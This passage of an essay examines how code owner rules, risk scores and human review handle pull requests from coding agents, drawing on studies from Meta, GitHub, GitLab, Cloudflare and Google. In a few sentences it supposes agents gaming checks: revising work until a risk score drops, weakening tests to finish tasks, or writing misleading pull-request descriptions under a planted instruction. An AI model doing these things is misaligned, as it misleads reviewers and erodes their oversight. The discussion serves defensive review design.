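Meta first used the score to relax code freezes, the periods when a company stops most changes because an outage would be especially damaging. During a partner event in 2024, developers merged more than 10,000 low-risk changes that a freeze would previously have blocked, with what Meta describes as minimal impact on its services. A freeze on part of the codebase is a kind of path rule, and the score let Meta block changes more selectively.

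Paraspatki and colleagues then tested the score as a way to assign reviewers. They took 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5% and randomly chose about half to get an additional expert reviewer. Authors who tried to merge one of these changes without resolving the warning also had to give a reason. Compared with the other group, authors abandoned 13% more changes, reviewers wrote 6% more comments, and 9.6% more changes had a final version that scored below the high-risk threshold. The time from publishing a change to merging it was only 0.45% longer.

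This is better evidence than most companies have for their code owner rules, but the trial measured comments and scores, not incidents. A revision may lower the score without making the change safer, and an agent could exploit this by revising its work until the score dropped. The trial also left out configuration changes, which Meta says are another large source of incidents.

Meta has since used the score to decide which changes can skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR that has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. To skip human review, a change by an AI tool must come from an approved source and have a low enough risk score. If it comes from a task with a good safety record, it must score in the safer half of all changes; otherwise it must score in the safest fifth. A second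 model then reads the code and rejects the change if it finds any sign of risk, such as a logic error. A change that fails any of these checks goes to a person.

Developers later reversed RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and the rate of production incidents was one fiftieth of the rate for other changes. RADAR is designed to select safe changes, and Meta didn't assign changes to it at random, so these comparisons make the system look better than it is, though they do suggest that the selection works.

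Adams and colleagues point out that checks on file paths can't determine what a change does, which is why RADAR has a model read the code. But RADAR also excludes some changes by location, even if they have a low score. It won't approve changes to open-source code or to code covered by US financial reporting law, and for human authors it also has lists of blocked files.

Few companies could copy the Diff Risk Score, because a company with three serious incidents a year has almost no data to train a model on. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Suh and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, tried at Amazon's Prime Video, that estimates risk from features of the change itself. Vercel's method is easier to adopt. It gives Google's Gemini the diff, title and description of each pull request and asks it to label the risk high or low. Changes to authentication,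 payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure count as high risk and always need a human reviewer. These categories are close to the usual list of protected paths, but the model can apply them to a file in any directory.

However, the agent often writes the title and description. It could mislead the model by mistakenly writing "Refactor, no change in behaviour", and a planted instruction could make it write something worse. A path rule does not depend on this text. It is also predictable, since a developer can look up whose approval a file needs before starting work, whereas a score may change with every commit or new version of the model.

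It seems safest to let a score add reviewers but never remove those a path rule requires. The shop would still require the payments team's approval for `src/payments/`, even when a change scores low. For the email change, the path rule would bring in only the platform team, but a model that detected the effect on login could add the identity team. The model might miss the connection, particularly if it was given only the diff, which might not contain the word "login".

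## Whether named owners review what they own

A `CODEOWNERS` file helps only if the people it names look at the changes. Lulla and colleagues checked how often owners do this, in what they describe as the first large study of the feature. They examined the `CODEOWNERS` files of 645 repositories, 562 of which held active software projects. From 222 of those 562, picked at random, they collected 844,492 pull requests and about 2.1 million reviews. The data end on 9 October 2024, before coding agents were opening pull requests in large numbers.

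### Which projects name owners

Only 6.75% of GitHub's 10,000 most-starred repositories had a `CODEOWNERS` file. Those repositories had a median of 204 contributors, compared with 135 in a random sample of the rest. Some of the others probably list their owners elsewhere, such as in a `MAINTAINERS` file, which GitHub doesn't use to request reviews.

Only 2% of the valid files had a line specifically for `/.github/workflows/`. The `CODEOWNERS` file gave an owner to at least 90% of all files in 430 repositories, and to no more than 10% in 127. Only 88 repositories were in between. Most projects seem either to put everything under a few maintainers or to pick out a handful of sensitive files, and larger projects more often do the latter. The shop in the worked example would count as high coverage because of its `*` line, although it names experts for particular directories. The high-coverage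 group therefore includes both one-line files and detailed ones.

### How often an owner takes part

Lulla and colleagues count an owner as taking part if they reviewed, approved or merged the pull request. The study gives several figures for participation, which differ because they cover different sets of pull requests.

| Pull requests counted | What an owner did | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One recent merged pull request from each of 81 high-coverage repositories | Reviewed, approved or merged | 42% |
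| One recent merged pull request from each of 81 low-coverage repositories | Reviewed, approved or merged | 38% |
| All pull requests in the dataset | Reviewed, approved or merged | 19% |
| All that changed an owned file after the repository added `CODEOWNERS` | Reviewed | 24% (low coverage), 26% (high coverage) |
| Those with an individually named owner, in 120 repositories that had at least ten | Approved | 41% in the median repository |

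The 42% and 38% are shares of repositories. Each repository contributed one pull request, which the researchers chose because it had changed an owned file. The 19% covers every pull request, including those that changed no owned file and so had no owner to take part. In low-coverage repositories, 89% of pull requests changed no owned file. Busy projects also weigh more heavily in the 19% because they have more pull requests.

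Most of these rates are too low, because GitHub hides the membership of private teams. If a line names only `@org/payments` and a payments engineer approves the change, the study doesn't count that as an owner's approval. About two thirds of the pull requests that changed owned files changed only team-owned ones. The last row of the table avoids this problem, so 41% is probably the best estimate of how often an owner approves in a typical project.

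Counting merges has the opposite effect. In the high-coverage sample, an owner merged the pull request in 40% of repositories but approved it in 26%. If the only line in a project's code owner file is `* @maintainer`, the maintainer probably merges most changes anyway, and each merge counts as owner participation even if the file made no difference.

The study also couldn't establish which repositories required an owner's approval. GitHub shows older branch protection settings only to administrators, and it doesn't publish the history of either kind of rule. In 15 of the 120 repositories, an owner approved at least 90% of the pull requests, and those projects most likely require it. In most of the others, an owner who ignored a review request probably broke no rule. The 41% is therefore weak evidence of how well a required approval works, but it does show that owners often don't respond when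 a team relies on a `CODEOWNERS` file alone.

### What changes when a project adds the file

Lulla and colleagues estimated the file's effect using a regression discontinuity design. They lined up the repositories by the date each one added `CODEOWNERS` and counted the owners' actions in each half-month for a year before and a year after. They left out the month on either side of the date, when people might still have been adjusting. Then they fitted one straight line to the earlier counts and another to the later ones. The earlier line shows where activity was already heading, so a gap between the lines at the adoption date estimates what the file changed. The estimate is sound only if nothing else that affects reviewing changed at the same time.

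Across the 139 repositories that named individuals as code owners, the owners' review actions jumped by about 2,700 per half-month at adoption, and their approvals and merges by about 1,300. Pull requests also became more frequent, so the change per pull request is more informative. Owners did 26% more reviewing per pull request in the year after adoption than in the year before, and 36% more approving and merging.

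The total amount of human review hardly moved. The study's counts work out as follows:

| Who reviewed | Review actions per pull request, year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Owners named in `CODEOWNERS` | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Other people who had written at least 5% of a file | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Everyone else | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| All people | 6.5 | 6.7 |

In these projects, the code owner file shifted review work to the owners without increasing the total. A team that names the payments engineers as owners of `src/payments/` can expect them to do more of the reviewing there and other people to do less. This may not make the reviews more expert, because the people who reviewed less in these projects were the ones who had written the code.

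"Everyone else" gained even more than the owners did, and the `CODEOWNERS` file doesn't explain that gain. Some people in this group were authors whom the researchers couldn't match to a GitHub account. Early authors may also have been gradually leaving their projects as newer people took over, which would happen with or without the file.

Another reason not to credit the file with the whole jump is that people who had written much of the code but weren't named in the file also began to approve, merge and write more when it was adopted. A project may well add `CODEOWNERS` because it is growing or reorganising, and either could raise everyone's activity. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the file from the effect of such changes.

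Naming owners didn't clearly slow projects down. The trend in merge times bent downwards in 19% of repositories and upwards in 13%, and about 65% showed no significant change. This is weak evidence that requiring owner approval wouldn't slow a team down, since many of these projects could presumably merge without waiting for an owner.

### Owners who rarely commit

Among individually named owners, 79% are outside their repository's top 100 committers. Lulla and colleagues interpret these owners as a governance layer. A security lead or a release manager may write little code and still be the right person to approve a change. Another possible explanation is that many of these owners have stopped taking part or never did.

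The researchers checked ten of these owners by hand and concluded that many were more active in reviewing than in coding. Their counts for 2022 to 2024 fit the other explanation at least as well. One owner in `nixpkgs`, a large collection of software packages, had reviewed 127 pull requests, and one in the build tool Bazel had reviewed 18. The other eight had each reviewed at most four, and half of them had reviewed none. Three of the owners with no reviews also had no commits or pull requests of their own.

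Ten people are too few to settle the question, and a low count doesn't prove neglect. An owner in Home Assistant, a home-automation project, may look after the code for a single brand of device, which might need one change a year. The data show owners missing from reviews rather than reviewing carelessly, since those who did take part left about as many comments and reviews per pull request as the code's main authors.

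A team can tell its own governance reviewers from its absent ones by counting reviews instead of commits. This command lists the merged pull requests that one person has reviewed since June:

```
gh search prs --repo org/shop --reviewed-by anna --merged-at ">=2026-06-01"
```

If an owner has an empty list and the directory has changed every week, the name in the file is not doing anything.

### An approval is not the same as a careful review

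When a branch requires code owner approval, a change waits for an absent owner instead of merging without their review. It is still unclear how carefully the owner will read the change.

Suppose an agent writes a database script that recalculates old refunds. One engineer runs it on a copy of the database, checks a few partial refunds by hand, and approves it. Another glances at the file name and approves it 20 seconds later. GitHub records the same approval in both cases. If the script is correct, the careful engineer may have no reason to comment, so the discussion may look the same too.

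Much of a proper review of an agent's work leaves no record. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere* advises reviewers to first scan the list of files and the size of the diff to decide how deeply to read, then check changes to the automation before reading any application code. For a workflow that runs an AI model, the questions include whether its token has write access when it only needs to read, and whether the workflow runs the model's output as a command without checking it.

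Requiring approval may lower the average quality of reviews. Someone who reviews voluntarily has usually decided that the change deserves attention, while a required owner may just want to unblock a colleague. Lulla and colleagues found that approvals and merges per pull request rose by 7% after adoption while reviewing stayed flat. But approvals can also rise for harmless reasons, and the study counted actions without assessing how thorough they were, so it can't show whether quality fell. A more direct test is to check whether the owner's review had raised any of the last few faults that reached customers through `src/payments/`.

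### Who reviews agents' changes

None of the available studies of agent pull requests records whether a reviewer was a code owner, so how often and how well owners review agents' work must be inferred from data on reviewers in general. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,860 repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for pull requests from people. The median time to merge an agent pull request also rose, from about 20 minutes to two to three hours, but was still below the human median of around eight hours.

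The person who looks at an agent's pull request is often the one who started the agent. Averaged across projects, the author was the only human in the discussion for 40.1% of agent pull requests and 21.5% of human ones. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that submitters themselves merged 77.5% of accepted agent pull requests and 57.6% of accepted human ones.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that these numbers support opposite conclusions, depending on whether the agent counts as the author or as a tool. If the agent is the author, the developer who ran it is an independent reviewer, and agents' code gets more independent review than people's code does. If the agent is a tool, the developer is checking their own work. For a protected path, whether the reviewer knows the code matters more than whether they count as independent.

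Projects also seem to decide which agent changes need human review. Of the agent pull requests that dealt with tests, 69% had no human reviewer, compared with 41% of refactorings and 25% of bug fixes. Agarwal and colleagues see this as a judgement about risk. That judgement is questionable, because an agent can finish a task by weakening a test.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests from agents and people in the same repositories. Its totals imply that at least one person reviewed about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of people's. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with fewer than 2% on people's work. The researchers treat these instructions as steering rather than evaluation, which seems too strict, since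 a developer may have to read the whole diff to know what to ask for. But their category for human review is generous, since it includes comments that say only "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to code ownership. It looked at the ownership of the pull request's author, not the reviewer, and defined an owner as someone who had already written lines in the project. Newcomers who used an agent got less scrutiny than the people who owned the most code, though you would expect them to get more. Of the newcomers' merged pull requests, 87% had no comment or review from anybody else, compared with 61% for the people who owned the most code.

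One repository could explain much of that gap. The study draws on AIDev, where `mochilang/mochi` is heavily represented, and if most of that project's pull requests fall into the newcomer group, the 87% largely reflects how that project works. Still, path rules are most useful when newcomers work with agents. They can produce a plausible change to code they have never read, and the rule sends it to somebody who should know that code.

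### How closely people read agents' changes

Studies disagree on whether agents' pull requests get more review comments than people's. Agarwal and colleagues found no review comments on half of the agents' pull requests, compared with 38% of people's. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human ones, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review. More comments may mean reviewers were more careful, or that they had more to correct.

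In a sample of 475 merged agent pull requests, *On the Use of Agentic Coding* found that 214 had changed between submission and merge. In 102 of them, about one in five of the full sample, the changes fixed bugs in how the program worked. A reviewer, the developer or the agent might have spotted the bug, but an owner who approved the first version without reading it would have approved the bug too.

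Reviewers generally say they are stricter with agents. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they require more evidence before they approve AI-written code. If some doubt remained, 44% would block an AI-written pull request, compared with 19% for a human one. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause for 29%, twice the share for human pull requests. A `CODEOWNERS` line helps with part of this problem by naming someone who will look after the code later, but it doesn't supply anyone who can explain why the agent wrote it that way.

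Reviewers' accounts of how they read code can differ from what they do. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 software practitioners to review four short Python files while a device tracked their eyes. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied which ones. Participants looked at labelled code for longer, by up to 60% in the most complex passages, and many said they had read it more thoroughly. However, closer reading normally shortens the eyes' jumps from one point to the next, and these jumps were the same length with or without the label.

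The researchers conclude that the label led participants to spend more time on the review but not to be more thorough. I'm more cautious, because eye movements are an indirect measure and extra time on a difficult passage may itself be useful. The experiment included planted faults but didn't measure how many the participants found. Rahman and colleagues describe a larger experiment that did measure the outcome, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. An AI label made no detectable difference, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

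*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers. 69% of those who answered agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agent-generated code, and 51% had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Half required additional human review for high-risk changes. A path rule automatically requires such review for the files it covers.

The same few code owners also see one agent's work again and again, which may lead them to check it less closely. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, and compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. The typical review came 13.5 hours after the pull request opened, up from 3.9,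 probably because of a longer queue. Approval of human pull requests in the same repositories fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because people who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept reading as closely. But the comment counts don't really show that reviewers stopped reading closely. Reviewers would also have approved more and commented less if the agents' code had improved and they found fewer problems. The agents did receive updates during those months, and the study had no measure of code quality that could show whether their code got better.

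Yu and colleagues suggest a remedy that is easy enough to try anyway: rotating reviewers, so that no one person handles most of an agent's pull requests, and having a second person look at some of the changes after a long run of approvals. Rotation is easier if the `CODEOWNERS` line names a team, because a single named owner has to review every change the agent makes to the files that line covers.

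## Review load when one agent change needs many owners

Even careful owners can hold up a pull request if its files belong to ten different teams. Changes that broad used to be rare, partly because renaming a function everywhere is tedious by hand. An agent can do that in an afternoon, and it can also upgrade a library or reformat the whole codebase. Each file it edits may add another owner who has to approve.

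### How owners add up

The number of approvals a change needs depends on how many teams own the affected files, not on how many edits it contains. Suppose the shop in the worked example asks an agent to rename its logging function from `log` to `logEvent`. The platform team has to approve because the function is in `src/utils/`. The identity and security teams also have to approve, because the login code and a few scripts in `.github/` call the function. The payments code calls it 90 times, but those edits add only one more team, for a total of four.

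The opinion essay *CODEOWNERS for the Fleet* (tianpan.co) describes a hypothetical agent that replaces an outdated logging call in 400 directories, causing GitHub to request reviews from 40 teams at once.

GitHub allows the merge only after every required team has approved, so the merge waits for the slowest team. If each team has a 0.8 probability of answering within a working day, independently of the others, the chance that five teams all do so is 0.8^5, or 33%. The last two columns of the table are also based on the assumption that a team that misses one day is just as likely to answer on the next.

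| Teams that must approve | All answer within one day | All answer within two days | Average wait for the last team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 96% | 1.3 days |
| 5 | 33% | 82% | 1.9 days |
| 10 | 11% | 66% | 2.3 days |
| 40 | under 0.1% | 20% | 3.2 days |

For ten teams to all answer within a day 80% of the time, each would have to manage it about 98% of the time.

Real teams aren't independent. If an engineer belongs to three of the teams, one review may cover all three, which shortens the wait. But the assumption about the second day is probably too optimistic. A team often misses the first day because the one person who knows the code is away all week, and that delays the change however quickly the other nine teams review it.

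The code also keeps changing during the wait. Another developer may edit one of the same lines, which causes a merge conflict, or add a new call to `log` that the agent's change doesn't cover.

### When one fix cancels every approval

If a team has set GitHub to dismiss outdated approvals, GitHub records the diff each reviewer approved. If the diff later changes, the approval no longer counts.

Suppose nine of ten teams have approved the rename. The tenth, the payments team, asks the agent to keep the old name in one file because an accounting script searches for it. The agent pushes the fix two minutes later. The fix doesn't change the other nine teams' files, but it changes the pull request's diff, so all nine have to approve again. With the probabilities above, two full rounds take 4.6 days on average, compared with 3.6 if only the payments team had to review again.

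Changes that need approval from more teams are more likely to need a second round of review. If each team has a 10% chance of asking for a correction, a pull request that needs five teams' approval has a 41% chance of needing at least one correction, and one that needs ten teams' approval has a 65% chance.

A pull request can lose its approvals even if nobody edits the agent's work. GitHub's documentation says this can happen when someone clicks "Update branch", which brings in the latest changes from the base branch, or merges a related pull request. When a branch has required tests, GitHub by default also requires a pull request to be up to date with the base branch before merging. In a busy repository, other people's merges could keep making the rename out of date, and each update could cancel approvals that took days to collect. An administrator can turn off the up-to-date requirement,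 but then the tests may pass on an old version of the code and fail after the merge.

Developers often push again after a first review. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes an automatic reviewer that runs on each new merge request and again when the engineer pushes fixes, averaging 2.7 runs per merge request. Many of those pushes probably responded to the AI's comments before any person had approved, so the figure overstates how many human approvals a new commit would cancel.

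Whoever runs the agent can avoid some repeat reviews by waiting until every team has commented, then asking for all the corrections in one push. It's tempting to ask for each correction as soon as a team comments, because an agent needs only one comment and a couple of minutes to make it.

GitHub's milder setting, which requires an approval from someone other than the last person to push, would keep the nine approvals. That seems enough for a rename. But an administrator sets this rule for a whole branch, so it would also apply to next week's change to the card-charging code, where a new commit should get a full review.

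GitLab has an intermediate setting that removes approvals only from the code owners whose files changed. GitLab's *Edit merge request approval settings* explains that GitLab also gives each version of a diff an identifier, so it can detect when an update from the base branch doesn't alter the proposed changes.

The selective setting still removes more approvals than it should. GitLab's *Use patch-id to match CODEOWNER paths for enhanced selective resets* describes an engineer who approves a merge request for its database changes but is also an owner of the backend code. If the author then pushes a backend fix, GitLab removes both of that engineer's approvals, although the database files haven't changed.

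The people listed under `*` have the heaviest review load, since every file matches their pattern. In GitLab's *Reduce `*` CODEOWNERS rule*, from April 2026, its developers decided to replace that line in their own repository with narrower ones, such as `*.rb` for the backend maintainers. They had finished most of the backend work, but the frontend tasks were still open. Narrower patterns should lead to fewer cancelled approvals, and they send each file to someone who knows that kind of code. However, the new patterns didn't cover some top-level files and directories, and the developers still had to decide what to do with those.

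### Whether reviews are taking longer

In another post, Cloudflare reports that the four-week average of merge requests from its engineers rose from about 5,600 a week to more than 8,700 while they used more AI tools. In the week of 23 March 2026 they opened 10,952. These figures measure how much work reached reviewers but don't show how long it waited.

Yu and colleagues provide the best measurement of waiting. In their study, the typical wait for a review more than tripled between the first and second halves of each person's reviews. Agarwal and colleagues found longer merge times, but these are harder to attribute to waiting in a queue because people also began reviewing many more of the agents' pull requests. Some of the extra time may be spent reading code that nobody used to read.

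Companies' own accounts mostly agree that review has become the bottleneck. Salesforce reports in *Scaling Code Reviews* that AI made writing code faster while pull requests took longer to get through, and that senior reviewers were switching between several large AI-assisted changes every day. Salesforce has a reason to stress the problem, because the post introduces the review system it built in response. The tianpan.co essay repeats a claim that review times grew by about 90% at companies that use a lot of AI. Those companies differ from others in many ways, so the number is weak evidence of how much of the delay AI caused.

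These figures don't separate pull requests by number of owners, so the claim that having many owners slows a merge rests on the arithmetic above and on complaints from teams that have had this delay.

### What people do about the wait

When an agent's rename needs approval from four teams, the easiest response is to approve it without reading. A payments engineer sees 90 nearly identical edits, knows that three other teams are looking at them too, and can reasonably assume that someone else has checked them. But one of the edits might also remove the code that hides card numbers in the logs, and only the payments team would be likely to see why that matters.

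*Large-Scale Changes*, Wright's chapter in the 2020 book *Software Engineering at Google*, explains that code owners at Google often gave tool-generated changes "only cursory review" because they had come to trust the engineers who made them.

Another response is to make some owners' approval optional. GitLab originally let administrators enforce either every section of the file or none, so a team that only wanted to hear about changes had to become a required approver. GitLab's *Designate optional sections in the codeowners file* proposed optional sections, which arrived in version 13.8. A caret before a section's name, as in `^[Data]`, makes GitLab show the owners without requiring their approval. On GitHub, a reviewer entry with zero required approvals does much the same.

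GitLab's *Switch to optional CODEOWNER sections* proposes making code owner sections optional in GitLab's own codebase, except where compliance, security or availability requires them to be mandatory. It cites a merge request that needed five approvers and argues that adding more mandatory sections won't scale while the parts of the codebase are so entangled. However, Thong Kuah, who wrote the proposal, looked at 13 of his own recent merge requests and found only one that needed more than two approvals, though he notes that he doesn't do much feature work. If that is typical, the switch would remove required owner approval from every change to the optional sections, even though few changes need many approvers.

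In *Simplify Code Owners configuration*, balintbrews proposed making every section of the ownership file optional for Drupal Canvas, a page-building tool for the Drupal content management system. Each merge request would need one approval, from any maintainer other than its author. The sections would remain only for niche areas, to show whom to ask about a difficult decision. balintbrews gave the growing number of maintainers working in parallel as the reason, and didn't mention agents.

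There is no clear evidence that Canvas adopted the proposal. The file was still in use in March 2026, when rakhimandhania reported in *Add additional maintainers to Canvas AI* that too few people could merge work on the project's AI module. The suggested remedy was to name two more code owners for the module's directory and let them merge. This doesn't show whether the proposal was adopted, because new owners can be listed in an optional section as well as a mandatory one.

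Agents have since added to the project's review load. In *Introduce LLM guardrails to nudge Canvas contributors' AI use towards higher quality*, Leers (2026), one of the main reviewers, writes that AI has generated most of the community's merge requests for months and that much of the code duplicates things the project already has. This is one reviewer's impression, not a count. Any maintainer can check that new code works, but it takes someone who knows the area to notice that it repeats an existing function, and the proposal would not require anyone to ask that person.

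A third response is for an administrator to exempt the agent by adding its account to the ruleset's bypass list. This avoids having to chase approvals for the rename, but the exemption also covers all the agent's later tasks. If a change can't wait, it's safer for a person with bypass permission to merge that one pull request, which leaves a record and keeps the rules in place for the agent's next one.

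Cloudflare allows this kind of one-off override for its AI reviewer. If a human reviewer comments "break glass", the system approves the change whatever the AI found. Engineers used the override 288 times in a month, on 0.6% of merge requests. They probably use it rarely because the median AI review takes under four minutes and leans towards approval. Engineers would be much more tempted to override a review that took three days.

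### Splitting the change by owner

With one pull request per team, the ten teams no longer have to wait for each other. If each team answers within a day with probability 0.8, then on average eight of the ten pull requests can merge on the first day. Correcting the payments team's pull request also doesn't cancel the other teams' approvals.

How well this works depends on the change:

- A formatting pass splits easily, because a half-formatted codebase still runs.
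- A rename needs an extra step. The platform team first adds `logEvent` and keeps `log` as a second name for it, then each team's calls change over, and a final pull request deletes `log`.
- A library upgrade may not split at all. If the whole repository shares one `package.json`, every team gets the new version at the same moment, unless the agent can first make each team's code work with both versions.

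Splitting a change by owner is usually better than waiting for every approval, because eight merged parts and two late ones are easier to deal with than one pull request that has waited a week and now conflicts with `main`. The tianpan.co essay calls splitting "strictly worse" than approving the whole change once, because it leaves the migration half finished and needs more coordination. That is too strong as a general rule, but the risk is real, since the last two teams may never merge their parts and the codebase would then have two names for one function indefinitely.

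Splitting a change by owner also takes setup. Copilot opens one pull request per task, so somebody has to create a task for each owner. GitHub Agentic Workflows opens one per run by default. A team can raise the number with the `max` setting, and each pull request then gets its own branch and patch. The setting doesn't sort files by owner, so the team has to include that step in the agent's instructions.

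The same tool refuses to create a pull request that changes more files than `max-patch-files` allows, which is 100 by default. This is useful when an agent that was supposed to fix one bug has edited 600 files. But it is a crude limit on review load because it ignores who owns the files. The rename could need review from every team even if it stayed under the cap, and the tool would block an update to 150 regenerated help pages that only one team has to review.

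The cap is also easy to raise. The error message gives the number of files and the setting to change, so a developer in a hurry can raise the limit without considering whether the pull request should be smaller. Because the cap applies to each pull request, a run allowed to open three can change up to 300 files.

### Approving one rule instead of a thousand edits

Google combines splitting with a way to avoid asking every owner. Wright describes a process for changes that are too large to submit in one piece:

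1. The author writes a short document that explains the change and estimates how many parts it will have. The owners of the code being replaced review it, and a committee of about a dozen engineers decides how to proceed.
2. A program makes the edits, so that the author can run it again if the code changes in the meantime.
3. A tool called Rosie splits the result by project and owner, and runs every test that depends on each part's files.
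4. Rosie sends each part to a suitable owner and adds more reviewers if that person doesn't respond. Alternatively, it sends every part to one "global approver", who has authority over the whole codebase.

For mechanical changes, the committee often chooses a global approver, who knows what each edit should look like and uses a tool to approve the ones that match. The approver reads only the exceptions, such as a file with a merge conflict. Local owners still review the parts where their knowledge of the code matters. They can object and appeal to the committee, but they can't veto the change for their own directory. According to Wright, appeals are rare, and the system can submit thousands of changes a day.

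The drawback is that the payments team may never look at a change to its own code. Google accepts this because it has thorough tests, which many projects lack, as Moran's coverage figures suggest.

The process also depends on a program making the edits. A script that renames `log` makes the same change in every file, so one expert can review the rule and trust the individual edits. An agent that edits the files one at a time may follow the rule in 999 of them and then also change unrelated code in the next.

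This is also a problem for the essay's proposal to approve the transformation once, check a random sample of the edits, and give each team a few days to object. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 edits and a reviewer reads 50. If 50 of the 1,000 are wrong, the reviewer has about a 93% chance of seeing at least one. If only one is wrong, the chance is 5%. Sampling will therefore usually catch a faulty transformation that causes many errors, but it will probably miss a single mistake or a planted change.

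A better approach is to ask the agent for a script that makes the edits. The platform team reviews the script, which may be only 30 lines. An automatic check then runs it on `main` and confirms that the result matches the pull request exactly, so any extra edit is caught.

On GitHub, the shop could create global approvers by adding a small team, such as `@org/migrations`, to every line of its `CODEOWNERS` file, since one approval from any owner on a line is enough. Its members could then approve any change on those paths, including one to how the shop calculates refunds, because GitHub can't limit their authority to mechanical changes. A reviewer entry that names the payments team would still apply to payments code, so the rename would have to wait only for that team, which seems reasonable.

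### Matching the review to the risk

Cloudflare varies the amount of review with the size and location of each change. Its system sorts merge requests into three tiers:

| Tier | Which changes | AI agents that review | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 10 changed lines in up to 20 files | 2 | $0.20 |
| Lite | Up to 100 changed lines in up to 20 files | 4 | $0.67 |
| Full | Everything larger, and any change to a security-sensitive file | 7 or more | $1.68 |

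The system identifies security-sensitive files by their paths, such as anything in `auth/` or `crypto/`, so, like other path rules, it misses login code kept elsewhere. Because of the file limits, a rename that edits one line in each of 30 files gets a full review, although 30 changed lines in a single file would count as lite.

In the month to 9 April 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests. About 60% of the reviews were in the full tier, which limited how much work the lighter tiers could save.

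The tiers determine how many AI agents review a change but don't affect how many people must approve it. Cloudflare says the system doesn't replace human review. One weakness it lists, especially relevant to broad changes, is that the AI reviewer can detect when a change alters an interface other systems use but can't confirm that all of those systems have been updated.

The essay proposes extending the idea to human owners by giving each directory its own level of review for agents' work. Generated files could merge once the tests pass and the person who ran the agent has approved. Ordinary code would be reviewed by an AI and then by one person from the owning team. Login, billing and migrations would always get a full team review. The essay says teams are converging on something like this but doesn't name any that have done it.

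A team can use GitHub's existing controls to list generated directories in `CODEOWNERS` without an owner, give ordinary code a single owning team, and add a reviewer entry that requires two approvals for payments code. Reformatting the whole repository would then require review from fewer teams, and the payments engineers would still see the changes to their code.

An automatic risk rating can become outdated when an agent keeps pushing changes. GitLab's *MR Risk Assessment for Duo Code Review* proposes rating each merge request from low to critical when it opens or becomes ready for review, but not rating it again when somebody requests another review. An agent could open a merge request with a harmless rename, get a low rating, and then change the refund calculation in response to a comment. If the rating decided which owners had to approve, the payments team would be left out. A path rule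 would add the team as soon as the agent pushed an edit to `src/payments/`.

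## Ownership files that no longer match the code or the people

A path rule for `src/payments/` involves the payments team only while the payments code stays in that directory and the team keeps its name. The code can move, or the team can be renamed or disbanded, without anyone updating the `CODEOWNERS` file. This leaves a stale entry, a line in an ownership file or path list that no longer matches the code or the people responsible for it.

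### How entries go stale

Ownership files can become outdated when people leave or change jobs. If the line for the login code is `/src/auth/ @anna` and Anna resigns, the company removes her access, and nobody listed on that line can approve a change. If she moves to another department, she may keep her write access and remain the owner of code she no longer works on. Many owners are not among their project's top committers, and some of them may be in this position.

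Companies also rename, merge and dissolve teams. If a company renames `@org/payments` to `@org/money`, the engineers and their work stay the same, but the old name no longer refers to them. According to GitLab's *Troubleshooting Code Owners*, GitLab doesn't update the file when a user or group changes its name, so someone has to edit it.

Ownership files also go out of date when the code changes. A rule for `/src/payments/` doesn't cover files that someone has moved to `src/billing/`, and a new directory such as `src/giftcards/` has no specific rule until someone adds one.

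Coding agents can create and move files very quickly. A developer splitting `src/payments/` in two might once have spent days correcting imports, and would probably have discussed the new layout with the team first. An agent can make the split in one session. It has no particular reason to update `CODEOWNERS`, because the code compiles and the tests pass without that change.

### Failing open and failing closed

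Broken `CODEOWNERS` entries on GitHub mostly fail open, meaning they let changes through instead of blocking them. GitHub skips a line with invalid syntax, so the files it covers keep the owner from an earlier matching line, if there is one. If a line names someone who doesn't exist or lacks write access, GitHub doesn't assign that owner. Any other valid owner on the line can still approve changes, but if there is none, the files most likely have no owner, and anyone with write access can approve changes to them.

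GitHub ignores a `CODEOWNERS` file of 3 MB or more, which leaves the whole repository without code owner review. The limit is about 60,000 lines at 50 characters each, which a script could exceed by adding a line for every file in a very large repository.

A short file can also fail completely. Internet2, a US university network, hosts a copy of what appears to be one of GitHub's own projects. The copied `CODEOWNERS` file has two rules, and its page shows an "Unknown owner" error for both. One rule covers every file and names a GitHub team that presumably doesn't exist on Internet2's server. A company that buys another and copies its repositories could easily have the same problem.

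GitLab also ignores owners who don't exist or lack access. If none are left, GitLab approves the rule automatically because nobody can satisfy it. According to GitLab's *Merge request approvals*, this also happens when the only eligible approver is the author, or when a rule requires more approvals than there are eligible people. By that description, if `[Data][2]` requires two approvals and the data team shrinks from two people to one, the requirement drops from two approvals to none. Similarly, if the last remaining payments engineer runs an agent through their own account, the agent's change passes the payments rule without a review. On GitHub, the change couldn't be merged, because authors can't approve their own pull requests.

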